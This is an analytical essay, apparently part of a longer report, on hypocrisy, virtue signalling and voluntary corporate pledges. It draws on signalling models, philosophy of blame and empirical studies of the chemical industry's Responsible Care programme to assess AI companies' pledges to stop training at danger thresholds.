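Jeffers and Schaefer use a simple game to explain what purpose this dislike of hypocrites might serve. A vegan organisation wants to hire a committed vegan. The job is comfortable, so meat-eaters apply too, and they can easily claim to be vegans. The organisation gets a payoff of 1 if it hires a real vegan, 0 if it hires a pretender, and *a* if it turns the applicant away, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. An applicant, vegan or not, gets 1 if she is hired and 0 if she isn't. Let *p* be the share of applicants who are real vegans.

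Suppose first that lying costs nothing. The applicants' claims are then cheap talk, meaning that a message costs the same to send whether it is true or false. Every applicant says she is a vegan, so the organisation learns nothing from hearing it. Game theorists call this a pooling outcome. If the organisation hires an applicant, its expected payoff is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

It gets *a* by turning her away, so it should hire only if *p* is greater than *a*.

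Now suppose that people punish hypocrites, which reduces the payoff of anyone who sends a false signal by *c*. A pretender who gets the job ends up with 1 − *c*, while a meat-eater who admits to eating meat gets 0. If *c* is greater than 1, meat-eaters do better by admitting it, so only real vegans say that they are vegans. The claim has become a costly signal, meaning one that leads to a larger loss for an insincere sender than for a sincere one. This is a separating outcome, because the two kinds of applicant now say different things. The organisation can hire everyone who claims to be a vegan and turn away the rest, for an average payoff of *p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*.

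With *a* set at 0.5, the organisation does as follows per applicant:

| | 60% of applicants are vegans | 30% of applicants are vegans |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is free | It hires anyone and gets 0.6 on average. Four in ten of its recruits are pretenders. | It hires nobody and gets 0.5. |
| Lying costs more than 1 | It hires only vegans and gets 0.8 on average. | It hires only vegans and gets 0.65 on average. |

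Real vegans gain most from the penalty for pretending to be vegan when they are a minority, because without it none of them would get a job. Similarly, an AI company that means its safety pledge stands to gain when companies that don't mean theirs are punished.

If *c* is less than 1, pretenders still gain by lying to an organisation that believes them. If *c* is exactly 1, they gain nothing either way, and the applicants may pool, separate or do something in between. The cutoff is lower when the organisation is sceptical. If it believed only half of the claims, a pretender's expected gain would halve, so any *c* above 0.5 would deter her.

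In the model, the penalty also applies to a vegan who claims to eat meat. Similarly, a company might assure its investors that nothing will slow it down while its directors privately plan to stop at a danger threshold. Safety campaigners might well prefer this company to one that means what it tells investors, but it is still sending a false signal.

The model explains both oddities of hypocrisy. If good words could offset bad deeds, pretenders would get credit for their words even after exposure, and little would deter them. Content independence matters because it means more people punish hypocrites. Jeffers and Schaefer imagine a chain-smoker called Avital who lectures everyone about the harms of smoking. If only people who disapproved of smoking objected to her, smokers wouldn't punish her, and people who pretend to oppose smoking would have less to fear.

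This argument is about what the norm does for a society, and it doesn't require people who condemn hypocrites to be thinking about trust. Jeffers and Schaefer present it as the best explanation of the pattern and leave others to test it against rival theories.

### What hypocrisy costs in practice

Hypocrites don't always get caught, so *c* should be read as an expected cost, the probability of exposure multiplied by the penalty. If the probability is 10 per cent, *c* exceeds what the speaker gains by pretending only when the penalty is more than ten times that gain. If a company expects a false pledge to save it $50 million by persuading legislators to drop a bill, the penalty would have to be more than $500 million.

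A 10 per cent chance of exposure may even be too high an estimate for a pledge to stop training at a danger threshold. Suppose there is a one in five chance that any of the company's models reaches the threshold in the next few years, and an even chance that outsiders would find out if the company then carried on. The chance of exposure is then 10 per cent, and the directors who made the pledge may have left with their bonuses before it happens. Public anger would have to be extremely damaging to deter them by itself, which is one reason to want fines and outside inspectors as well.

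The same penalty also deters some people more than others. Jeffers and Schaefer point out that someone who cares a lot about reputation may face a *c* above 1 where a thicker-skinned person doesn't, so a realistic norm deters only some hypocrites. Raising the penalty until it deterred everyone wouldn't be sensible, because punishing people burdens those who do it.

Sometimes the penalty is clearly too low. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, conclude that people sometimes, but not always, judge hypocrites more immoral than ordinary wrongdoers. The psychologist Elizabeth Huppert, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes six studies in which she and her colleagues compared liars who had said that lying is never acceptable with liars who had said that it sometimes is. Participants judged the hypocrites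 more moral and trusted them more. They were also more willing to vote for hypocritical politicians than for flexible ones who told the same lies. This held even for participants who thought that lying was sometimes acceptable.

Huppert's explanation is that people still treat an absolute stance as a sign of commitment after the speaker has violated it. Local government officials across the United States predicted that their constituents would trust them more after a lie if they had endorsed absolute honesty than if they had admitted to flexible views. In the model, *c* is below 1 here because an exposed hypocrite still does better than someone who told the truth about her standards.

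Flexible speakers admit something different from the honest hypocrites whom Jordan's participants treated leniently, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. An honest hypocrite says that the behaviour is wrong and that he sometimes does it, while a flexible speaker says that it isn't always wrong. A company that says "we ought to stop at this threshold, and we might fail to" resembles the honest hypocrite. A company that says "we will stop unless our rivals carry on" is closer to the flexible speaker, and may lose trust even if that is exactly what it intends. This gives companies a motive to leave the condition out of the headline.

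The penalty also depends on who is judging. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal*, a preprint on climate advocates, reports two studies with a total of 962 participants. Participants blamed people more for environmentally damaging actions if those people had spoken out for climate protection than if they had said nothing. The effect was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy, and when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side. If safety pledges work similarly, the people who care most about AI safety may be rather forgiving of companies they see as allies.

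Opponents have the reverse bias. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people mostly bring up others' inconsistencies to dismiss a message they find threatening. Someone who dislikes being told to fly less can change the subject to the speaker's own flights. Jeffers and Schaefer accept that many political accusations are in bad faith, but reply that these may still deter false signals, because a politician who needs swing voters has to worry about accusations whatever the accuser's motives. They suggest giving extra praise to people who expose hypocrisy on their own side to their own disadvantage. In University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025), Schaefer adds that knowing the norm's purpose helps people tell proper accusations from political misuse.

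### Standing to blame

Many philosophers instead explain the wrong of hypocrisy by focusing on hypocritical blame, in which someone condemns another person for a fault he shares. The usual retort is "Who are you to blame me?" On these accounts, the hypocrite lacks the standing, roughly the right, to blame the other person, even if that person deserves it. Fritz and Miller (2021) describe two established explanations of why the hypocrite lacks this standing.

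Fritz and Miller have defended the moral equality account, which holds that hypocrites exempt themselves from standards they apply to others, and so implicitly reject the equality of persons on which the right to blame depends. This captures the unfairness of hypocrisy well, but Piovarchy, in *Hypocritical Blame as Dishonest Signalling*, collects several objections. One, from Patrick Todd, is that the account seems to bar Western citizens from blaming any terrorists unless they are equally disposed to blame all equally bad terrorists. Another concerns "hypercrites", who blame themselves more than they blame others. They also apply unequal standards, but hardly anyone thinks they lose the right to criticise. Jeffers and Schaefer add that when hypocrites apologise, they usually do so for failing to meet their own standards, and they don't usually apologise to the people they blamed. *Why the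 Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) tries to rebut three of the main challenges to the account.

On the alternative view, people lose the standing to condemn others when they aren't committed enough to the value they invoke. This explains why a thief who has reformed and made amends can condemn theft, while someone who would steal at the first opportunity can't. It also explains why someone who funds terrorists for profit can't condemn terrorism, even if he would never plant a bomb himself. The view's weakness, as Piovarchy says, is that its supporters haven't explained why a lack of commitment matters so much.

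Piovarchy's own answer relies on signalling. Many people will cooperate only if they expect enough others to do so. If one of them would stop after seeing three people cheat, and another after seeing four, then three cheats can lead the first to stop, which leads the second to stop, and cooperation can collapse. Blame helps to prevent this by showing that the blamer is committed to the norm and will act against those who break it. The signal is credible because the blamer risks retaliation and may lose the benefits of dealing with the person he blames. If uncommitted people could blame freely, others would eventually stop treating blame as evidence of commitment. On this view, asking "Who are you to blame me?" helps keep the signal reliable.

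Some evidence suggests that hypocritical blamers do care less. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, 61 people chose between earning more money by giving an anonymous stranger more electric shocks and earning less by giving fewer. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy someone else was for choosing the harmful option in the same set of trials. People who blamed others for choices like their own tended to be less motivated to help. The study is small and shows only a correlation.

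The idea that hypocrites lack standing to blame others explains why an AI company that is racing ahead sounds absurd when it scolds its rivals for racing. It explains less about insincere pledges, because a pledge needn't blame anybody. The signalling account covers pledges, praise and professions of value as well as blame. Isserow and Klein's broader proposal in *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority*, that hypocrites have undermined their own claim to moral authority, also covers all of these. A company that asks legislators to defer to its judgement on safety claims such authority, and undermines that claim if it ignores its own advice.

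A criticism can be true even if the critic has lost the standing to make it. A reckless company may be right that its rival is reckless, and the public may be better off knowing it. *The good and the wrong of hypocritical blaming* (2023) accepts that on serious matters hypocritical blame often seems better than silence, but argues that it is still wrong.

### Frightened pretenders and weak believers

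In the hiring game, a pretender who claims to be a vegan always incurs the penalty, but a company that makes a pledge it doesn't mean can still keep it. Suppose that a false pledge is again worth 1, that breaking it carries an expected cost of 1.2, and that keeping it would cost 0.7 in lost business. The company gets −0.2 if it pledges and breaks the pledge, 0 if it doesn't pledge, and 0.3 if it pledges and keeps the pledge. It will therefore make an insincere pledge of restraint and then keep it.

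Fear of exposure has changed the company's conduct, so legislators get the restraint they wanted. But sincere and insincere companies again make the same pledge, and legislators still can't tell them apart. Jeffers and Schaefer consider only mismatches between words and actions, so on their account this company isn't a hypocrite. Piovarchy would presumably disagree, since he holds that honestly signaling commitment requires being committed.

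The disagreement matters in practice because a frightened company is only as reliable as the threat. If it trains a model in secret for internal use, it is less likely to be exposed and has less reason to stop. *A Theory of Hypocrisy* (Spiro and Hallman, 2022) describes a related problem. In its model, the people society would most despise and those it most reveres can both end up behaving impeccably, while everyone in between behaves less well. Observers then can't tell which of the two an impeccable person is. Similarly, a company's spotless record doesn't show whether the company is sincere or frightened.

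A sincere company that breaks its pledge through weakness raises the opposite problem. Jeffers and Schaefer put an honest speaker's risk of punishment at close to zero, though they note that intentions change, people make mistakes and accusations can be false. The risk may be much larger for a company under heavy competitive pressure. The more often sincere companies fail, the less room there is for a penalty that deters pretenders without also deterring sincere companies from pledging. Suppose that a pretender would always break the pledge when tested, that a sincere company would break it one time in five, and that outsiders would discover one breach in ten and couldn't tell weakness from pretence. If we ignore the cost of keeping the pledge, a penalty above 10 times the gain from pledging would deter the pretender, and one above 50 times the gain would also deter the sincere company. If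 sincere companies broke the pledge half the time, the upper limit would fall to 20 times the gain.

Weakness can be less dramatic than a loss of nerve. Most people aim to be about as good as those around them, not to be saints, and feel entitled to relax their standards when they see others doing so. Directors can sincerely believe that every developer ought to stop at a danger threshold and still decide to carry on because their rivals have.

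Whether a company is being hypocritical depends on exactly what it said. An environmentalist who campaigns for a carbon tax and keeps driving isn't obviously a hypocrite, since she may think that one person's driving makes no difference and only a rule for everyone will help. Similarly, an AI company can call for a law that would make all developers stop, and carry on until the law passes, without contradicting itself. It becomes a hypocrite if it also condemns its rivals for carrying on, or lets people believe that it would stop alone.

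A company resembles the honest hypocrites in the experiments if it discloses doubts about its resolve when it makes the pledge. An admission after a journalist has exposed the breach comes too late, because the company has already benefited from being believed.

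## Virtue signalling and support for norms

An AI company might join an industry pledge to stop training at a danger threshold mainly because joining makes it look responsible, and then keep the pledge fully. It hasn't lied, but critics may still accuse it of virtue signalling, which means using moral talk to make oneself look good. Philosophers disagree about whether this is wrong, and some think it helps good norms to spread. They mostly have individuals on social media in mind, but their arguments are also relevant to companies.

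### The charges against grandstanding

Much of the debate responds to Tosi and Warmke's *Moral Grandstanding* (2016). They say someone grandstands when she contributes to public moral discussion in large part because she wants others to think her morally respectable. Their test is whether she would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of her. She may or may not mean what she says. A politician who fakes concern for factory workers to win votes is grandstanding, and so is one who cares deeply about them and also wants the credit. Their *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression* also counts people who only want to look decent or stay in good standing with their group. A company that joins a pledge to avoid being the only developer missing from the list would therefore qualify.

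Their main argument starts from a premise about what public moral talk is for, namely to improve people's moral beliefs or their behaviour. They think grandstanding interferes with this:

- It breeds cynicism. Once listeners notice that people often moralise for credit, they discount moral talk in general, including talk from people who mean it.
- It escalates. Ann wants to censure a senator who has misbehaved. Biff says that anyone who cared about justice would remove the senator from office, and Cal suggests criminal charges. Each has to outdo the last to look good, so the group drifts towards extreme views for reasons unrelated to what the senator did.
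- It is a form of free riding. Moral talk works because most people use it for its proper purpose, and the grandstander exploits their restraint to gain status. Tosi and Warmke think this makes even a single harmless act of grandstanding disrespectful.

They also think grandstanding reveals a self-absorbed character, since it uses other people's suffering for self-promotion. But they accept that it sometimes does good, for example by drawing attention to a neglected problem, and they argue only for a strong presumption against it.

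Cynicism is a real worry for corporate pledges, but the charges of escalation and free riding are weaker when a company keeps its word. If one developer pledges to stop at a certain threshold and a rival tries to outdo it by pledging to stop earlier, the public may well benefit. Free riders normally avoid a sacrifice that others make, but a company that forgoes revenue to keep its pledge has sacrificed as much as anyone.

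### Signalling as a proper use of moral talk

In *Is Virtue Signalling a Perversion of Morality?*, the philosopher Neil Levy disputes the premise about what moral talk is for, because he thinks one of its central functions is to show others one's commitment to shared rules. Cooperation is risky in large societies, where cheats can move from group to group. Religions reduce the risk by requiring fasting, tithing and other sacrifices that few people would make without believing. Some scholars use this to explain why early Quaker business people trusted one another. Levy suggests that moral talk takes over this function as societies become more secular.

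A reader of Levy's essay argued that it needed to show that signalling does more good than harm. Levy replied that his claim about the role signalling plays was empirical, and could be true whether its effects were good or bad. The reader then objected that Tosi and Warmke's claim is about what moral talk ought to achieve, so a description of its actual role can't refute it. This objection seems right, because a practice can have a function without being worth defending. The Quaker comparison also suits companies that make a sacrifice by giving an outside body the power to halt training better than it suits companies that give up almost nothing by posting a statement on a website.

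Levy also argues that when many people confidently condemn a practice, their agreement is some evidence that it is wrong. Fanciullo and Hill set out this argument in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?* before criticising it. Such agreement is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable someone's judgement is. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that each share is $43 while the other gets $45. If several competent people then check the sum and also get $43, the friend who got $45 should doubt her arithmetic. What Tosi and Warmke dismiss as "piling on" lets listeners count how many people agree. On this view, if twenty AI companies endorse a danger threshold, outsiders have more reason to think it sensible.

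Levy also answers the charge that virtue signallers are hypocrites. He thinks the charge could mean either that their motives are impure or that they lack the virtue they display. On motives, he cites an experiment by Jillian Jordan and David Rand in which people reported less outrage at a wrong when they had better ways to signal their virtue. Since participants were anonymous and had nobody to impress, Levy concludes that concern for reputation shapes what people really feel, not just what they pretend to feel. This is little reassurance about companies, because their statements go through a communications department.

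In discussing missing virtue, Levy compares dishonest signallers to hoverflies, which look like wasps but can't sting. Mimicry works only if there are enough real wasps, and he infers that most virtue signallers are probably honest. This doesn't follow, because pretending can work even when most people are pretending, provided that listeners lose enough by ignoring the honest minority. In the hiring game from the previous section, for example, an organisation that gets only 0.2 from turning an applicant away should hire everyone even if just 30 per cent are real vegans.

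### How vanity spreads a norm

In *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, Westra accepts Tosi and Warmke's view of what moral talk is for but thinks vanity can serve that purpose. He relies on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow provided they believe that most of the people whose opinion matters to them follow it, and that most of those people think one ought to. For example, people queue for a bus because others are queuing and would be angry with anyone who pushed in.

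If that is why people follow a norm, moral argument alone often won't change it. Westra gives the example of duelling in Britain, where gentlemen kept duelling long after they knew the arguments against it. According to the historical account he follows, they stopped when duelling came to look vulgar, partly because the popular press ridiculed it.

Westra describes the spread of a better norm in three steps. Sincere advocates propose it, people who want to look good repeat it loudly, and many more people then follow it because they conclude that their peers now expect them to. He thinks this happened with flying. Climate activists began to shame frequent flyers, others found that joining in made them look good, and air travel fell noticeably in several countries at around the same time. The timing doesn't prove that shame caused the fall, but the mechanism is plausible, because few people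 are virtuous enough to champion an unpopular rule for its own sake, and the prospect of praise can make the risk of speaking out worthwhile for the rest.

Something similar could happen among AI companies. Several boards might privately favour stopping at a threshold but assume their rivals would think them foolish. If rivals start joining a pledge, even for publicity, that assumption becomes harder to maintain.

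### Norm signalling without vanity

Fanciullo and Hill reply that Levy and Westra credit vanity with the benefits of norm signalling. In Fanciullo and Hill's terms, to signal a norm is to express commitment to it, and so show others that it has support, whatever one's motive. Every virtue signaller does this, but people can also do it without wanting admiration. Someone who fasts for religious reasons shows commitment to the faith even if he doesn't care who notices. The benefits Levy lists don't depend on a wish for praise either. A speaker without that wish would give listeners just as much evidence if he expressed the same view with the same confidence and at the same personal sacrifice.

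This is a good answer to Levy, but it doesn't fully answer Westra, who thinks that without vanity there would be too few signals. Fanciullo and Hill accept that vanity may speed up moral progress, but point out that it can speed up moral decline in the same way, because vain people champion whatever impresses their own group. They imagine gun owners who are willing to consider tighter checks after a school shooting, until some of them start competing to reject any restriction. What counts as virtue varies with the audience. The Irish Times' *Pete Hegseth and Pedro Sánchez embody two types of virtue signalling* (2026) describes how Hegseth, the US secretary of war, signals virtue by posting videos of himself doing push-ups.

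Fanciullo and Hill conclude that we have little reason to expect vanity to produce a net benefit. They may be right about virtue signalling in general, but a particular pledge can still be worth encouraging if we have independent reason to think its content is good. The effect of vanity then depends heavily on what earns praise. If journalists admire long safety policies, vain companies will write long ones, whether or not those policies require them to stop doing anything.

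A pledge can be insincere, however, even when vanity plays no part in it. Suppose a company joins a pledge only to head off a law and doesn't intend to keep it. Its directors would be delighted if legislators dropped the bill, even if those legislators thought them scoundrels. The directors aren't grandstanding by the disappointment test, but their pledge is completely insincere.

### Impure motives and insincere pledges

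Fanciullo and Hill separate virtue signallers by how much they believe in their cause. The "whole-hearted" believe in it, the "half-hearted" are indifferent and the "cold-hearted" reject it, but all three want the credit.

The sincerity of a pledge depends more on the intention to keep it than on belief in the cause. Directors who don't care about biological weapons may still decide to stop at the threshold because carrying on would ruin the company's name. They have the intention that "we will stop" expresses, so their pledge is sincere. If they add that they put safety before profit, that claim is insincere. Rozeboom (2025), in *Corporate Sincerity*, holds that a company is sincere in expressing values only if those values actually guide what it says or does. His examples include Starbucks, which lobbied for a law protecting same-sex marriage and also sells expensive drinks for Pride Month.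 People who ask whether it "really means it" want to know whether concern for gay people or for sales guides the company. Rozeboom treats this kind of sincerity as a condition of deserving moral credit. That seems the right role for motive, which affects how grateful the public should be to a company but not whether its pledge was honest.

Consumers may make a similar distinction. De Jong, Huluba and Beldad (2020), in *Different Shades of Greenwashing*, ran an experiment about cruise companies that varied whether a company told the truth about its environmental conduct and whether it took credit for something the law already required. Lies and half-lies both damaged the company's reputation compared with true green behaviour. Taking undeserved credit made no overall difference, but it hurt companies that had told the truth. People also judge motives. Westra and Kelly (2024), in *Natural Born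 Jerks?*, describe a study in which participants preferred less effective acts of charity to more effective ones if the less effective giver didn't seem to be seeking a good reputation.

Suppose that a company joins a safety pledge for its reputation and later keeps it by stopping at the threshold. If its directors always meant to stop, both Levy's defence and Westra's cover it, and the remaining complaint is about vanity. If they never meant to stop and gave in to pressure, Levy's defence no longer applies because, as Fanciullo and Hill point out, he concedes that virtue signalling provides good evidence only if it is honest on the whole. Westra's defence still applies. He admits that virtue signallers mislead people about their motives, but he thinks they can contribute to progress as long as they practise what they preach and others hold them to account. Rivals who see the company stop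 have reason to expect that others will too. This defends the pledge's effects, but the company still deceived the legislators who believed the pledge when it was made.

If the company continues past the threshold, Levy's argument can excuse it only if the directors meant the pledge and later lacked the resolve to keep it. Westra's argument can defend an insincere pledge, but not for long if the company breaks it. He expects exposure to make most signallers comply. In 2020, when companies posted messages of support for Black Lives Matter, people replied with examples of those companies' own racist policies and the question "This you?" Those examples were public, but a company can train a model in its own data centre without outsiders knowing.

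A norm can spread even if a company secretly doesn't comply with it, because Bicchieri's conditions concern what people *believe* others do. A rival might stop at the threshold because it wrongly thinks that the company would stop too. The public would then get some restraint, but only from the rival, and the non-compliant company would pull ahead. Westra doesn't defend this, and a defence would have to justify deceiving the rival, not just show that vanity is harmless.

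### Endorsements from strategic companies

Listeners often know or strongly suspect that companies join pledges for strategic reasons. Fanciullo and Hill argue that these endorsements differ from the diners' calculations because the speakers have ulterior motives, copy one another and exaggerate their confidence.

Copying matters most when there are many endorsements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If each of 11 jurors has a 60 per cent chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 jurors, the figure is about 98 per cent. Hill and Garner argue in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that a crowd of virtue signallers isn't reliable in this way, because people conform heavily in the settings where virtue signalling occurs, so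 their judgements aren't independent.

Copying can do far more damage than vanity to the value of endorsements as evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a proposed danger threshold has a 50 per cent chance of being sensible. A company that judges the proposal on its merits endorses it 80 per cent of the time if it is sensible and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't, so one endorsement should raise an outsider's confidence from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose that half of all companies endorse anything that looks good, and outsiders can't tell which half. One endorsement then raises their confidence only to 60 per cent. Ten independent endorsements would still raise it to 98 per cent, but if nine of the ten companies copied the first, it should stay at 60 per cent.

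A refusal, however, is as informative as it would be if no company were strategic. Only companies that judge on the merits refuse, so one refusal still lowers an outsider's confidence to 20 per cent. In practice, refusals are weaker evidence, because companies also refuse when a pledge would cost them too much.

Strategic endorsements are better evidence that a norm is popular than that it is sound. A company that joins a pledge to look good must think that its customers, staff or legislators favour the pledge, and it has a commercial reason to get this right. Westra's argument depends on this kind of information. But companies can all make the same mistake about what people favour. Bicchieri uses the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases in which people keep following a norm that none of them supports, because each thinks the others support it.

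In *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, Flowerree and Satta recommend that listeners respond to what an individual says rather than guess at the motives behind it, because vain and sincere moral claims usually sound the same and people are too ready to think badly of the other side. They exclude politicians and others who are always managing a message, a group that probably includes companies, but the advice still works well for pledges. Whatever a company's reasons for joining, outsiders can ask what it has agreed to stop, who would order the stop, and how anyone would know it had happened.

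## Greenwashing and voluntary pledges in other industries

Chemical companies in the United States have pledged since 1989 to keep reducing their pollution, and more than a thousand companies worldwide set carbon targets that ended in 2020. Researchers have compared these pledges with what the companies later did, and the results are mostly discouraging, although the chemical companies seem to have become better at preventing accidents.

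Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, offer a definition that suits this kind of comparison. A company greenwashes if it performs poorly on the environment and communicates positively about its performance. They sort companies into four groups:

| | Poor environmental performance | Good environmental performance |
|---|---|---|
| Communicates positively | Greenwashing company | "Vocal green" company |
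| Keeps quiet | "Silent brown" company | "Silent green" company |

A polluter can start greenwashing by advertising its environmental record, and a company that has long advertised a good record can start by letting it slip. The second company may have meant what it originally advertised, but it still counts because Delmas and Burbano's definition doesn't require evidence of intent. It does require a standard for a "poor" record, since almost any chemical plant looks dirty compared with a bakery. Some of their examples fit the definition awkwardly. They describe how General Electric advertised its environmental work in a campaign called "Ecomagination" while lobbying against new clean-air rules. Its words and deeds didn't match, but lobbying isn't quite the same as polluting.

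### Responsible Care

In December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Executives at other chemical companies realised that the public would blame them too. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King quote a vice-president of Dow Chemical who said that a company could have the best performance in the world and still suffer when another company had an accident. In opinion polls, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

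The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt it. It consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified what companies should organise, but not what they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had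 never done so. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another.

Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway. Executives might shame laggards at meetings, companies might come to care more about pollution, and companies with good methods might teach the others. Sceptics expected bad companies to join to hide their poor records, or to sign the codes and then do nothing. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because outsiders find it harder to identify the worst polluters once every company has adopted the same code.

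### Members compared with non-members

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 companies, using data from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and had roughly a third of the facilities. The emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals.

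Adding up pounds of chemicals would have been misleading because some are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox therefore calculated, for each facility and year:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released × toxicity weight)

The weight is one divided by the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the authorities. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

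Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join, as were large companies and those with well-known names. After joining, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox are careful about this last result, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. But that check relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would have made them look dirtier. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme helped its members cut pollution faster, and weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

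Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have turned campaigners' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the pledge helped reduce emissions at companies that hadn't made it. It's hard to be confident of this because other things also changed around 1990, including federal law on air pollution.

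### Selection effects

Any comparison of this kind is difficult because companies choose whether to make a pledge. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies of equal size, 40 are about to replace their old boilers and will cut their emissions by 30 per cent with or without a pledge, while the other 60 will cut nothing. A pledge to cut emissions is easy for the 40, so 30 of them sign it, along with 10 of the 60. The signatories then cut their emissions by 22.5 per cent on average, and everyone else by 5 per cent. The pledge looks very effective, although every company would have cut the same amount without it.

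Selection can also make a pledge look worse than it is. If the companies that find it hardest to reduce pollution join to get help, members may lag behind non-members even though the programme is helping them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow will have to pay for that cleanup anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. If it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana. Pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up the Louisiana plant, so if that pressure leads to a change in pollution there, membership is the likely cause. Economists call a factor like the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable.

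The method would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's statistical tests found no sign of such problems, though they acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid. For companies with only one plant, they had to rely on other instruments, such as whether the company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began.

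Their study measures pollution intensity, meaning toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee, at 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. Before the correction for selection, pollution intensity was more than 20 per cent higher at members' plants than at otherwise similar plants. After the correction, the difference shrank to between 2 and 5 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from the kind of company that joined rather than from the programme itself. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase, so if the programme made plants cleaner, the effect was probably small.

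In some versions of the analysis, which let the effect vary over time, membership raised pollution intensity by 7 to 9 per cent. Pollution intensity was falling by about 6 per cent a year across all plants, so this increase would cancel more than a year's progress. The estimate is rather weak, because it is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later used a larger sample and estimated that membership raised both pollution and pollution intensity by 15 to 16 per cent on average.

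A pledge to reduce pollution might increase it because regulators inspect members less closely, or because companies treat joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger didn't design their study to test these explanations, but they found that plants that were already fairly clean were more likely to get worse after joining, while some of the dirtiest improved, perhaps because they had the most to learn from other members. Improvement was very rare, though. Counting each plant once for every year in the data, they found a statistically significant increase in pollution in 2,459 cases among members and a significant reduction in only 77.

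If Responsible Care also led non-members to clean up, as King and Lenox suggest, comparing members with non-members would hide that benefit even after the correction.

### Fewer accidents

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from the same two economists. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again used instrumental variables to correct for selection. They found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 per cent. Matching each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

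In this case, companies made a public commitment and then did better than they otherwise would have. The same programme apparently worked for accidents but failed for pollution. Plant managers may have taken the safety codes more seriously than the pollution code because Bhopal was an accident.

Companies also have more to lose from an accident than from a steady release of toxic chemicals, which mostly harms the neighbours. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone. The companies responsible lost an average of 1 per cent of their expected stock-market value within five days, and a worker's death cost them a further 2.6 per cent.

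King and Lenox make a similar point by comparing chemical companies with fishermen. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch benefit directly when the fish recover. By contrast, the chemical companies were trying to protect their shared reputation, which they could do by changing what people thought of their pollution without reducing it.

They seem to have succeeded in protecting it. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies' share prices more after Bhopal than before, and that this effect shrank once Responsible Care existed. Investors may have thought, correctly, that members' plants had become safer. But the association had also spent millions on advertising and its members had given thousands of plant tours, so public relations may be part of the explanation.

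### Outside auditors and the industry's reply

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, the vice-president of Responsible Care, responded to Lenox's research by saying that the programme had changed significantly that year. A modern management system had replaced the old codes, and a new security programme included third-party checks. From 2005, the association required every member to be certified by an outside auditor.

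King and Lenox had suggested that the programme might lack "informed outsiders", which made third-party certification a promising reform. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

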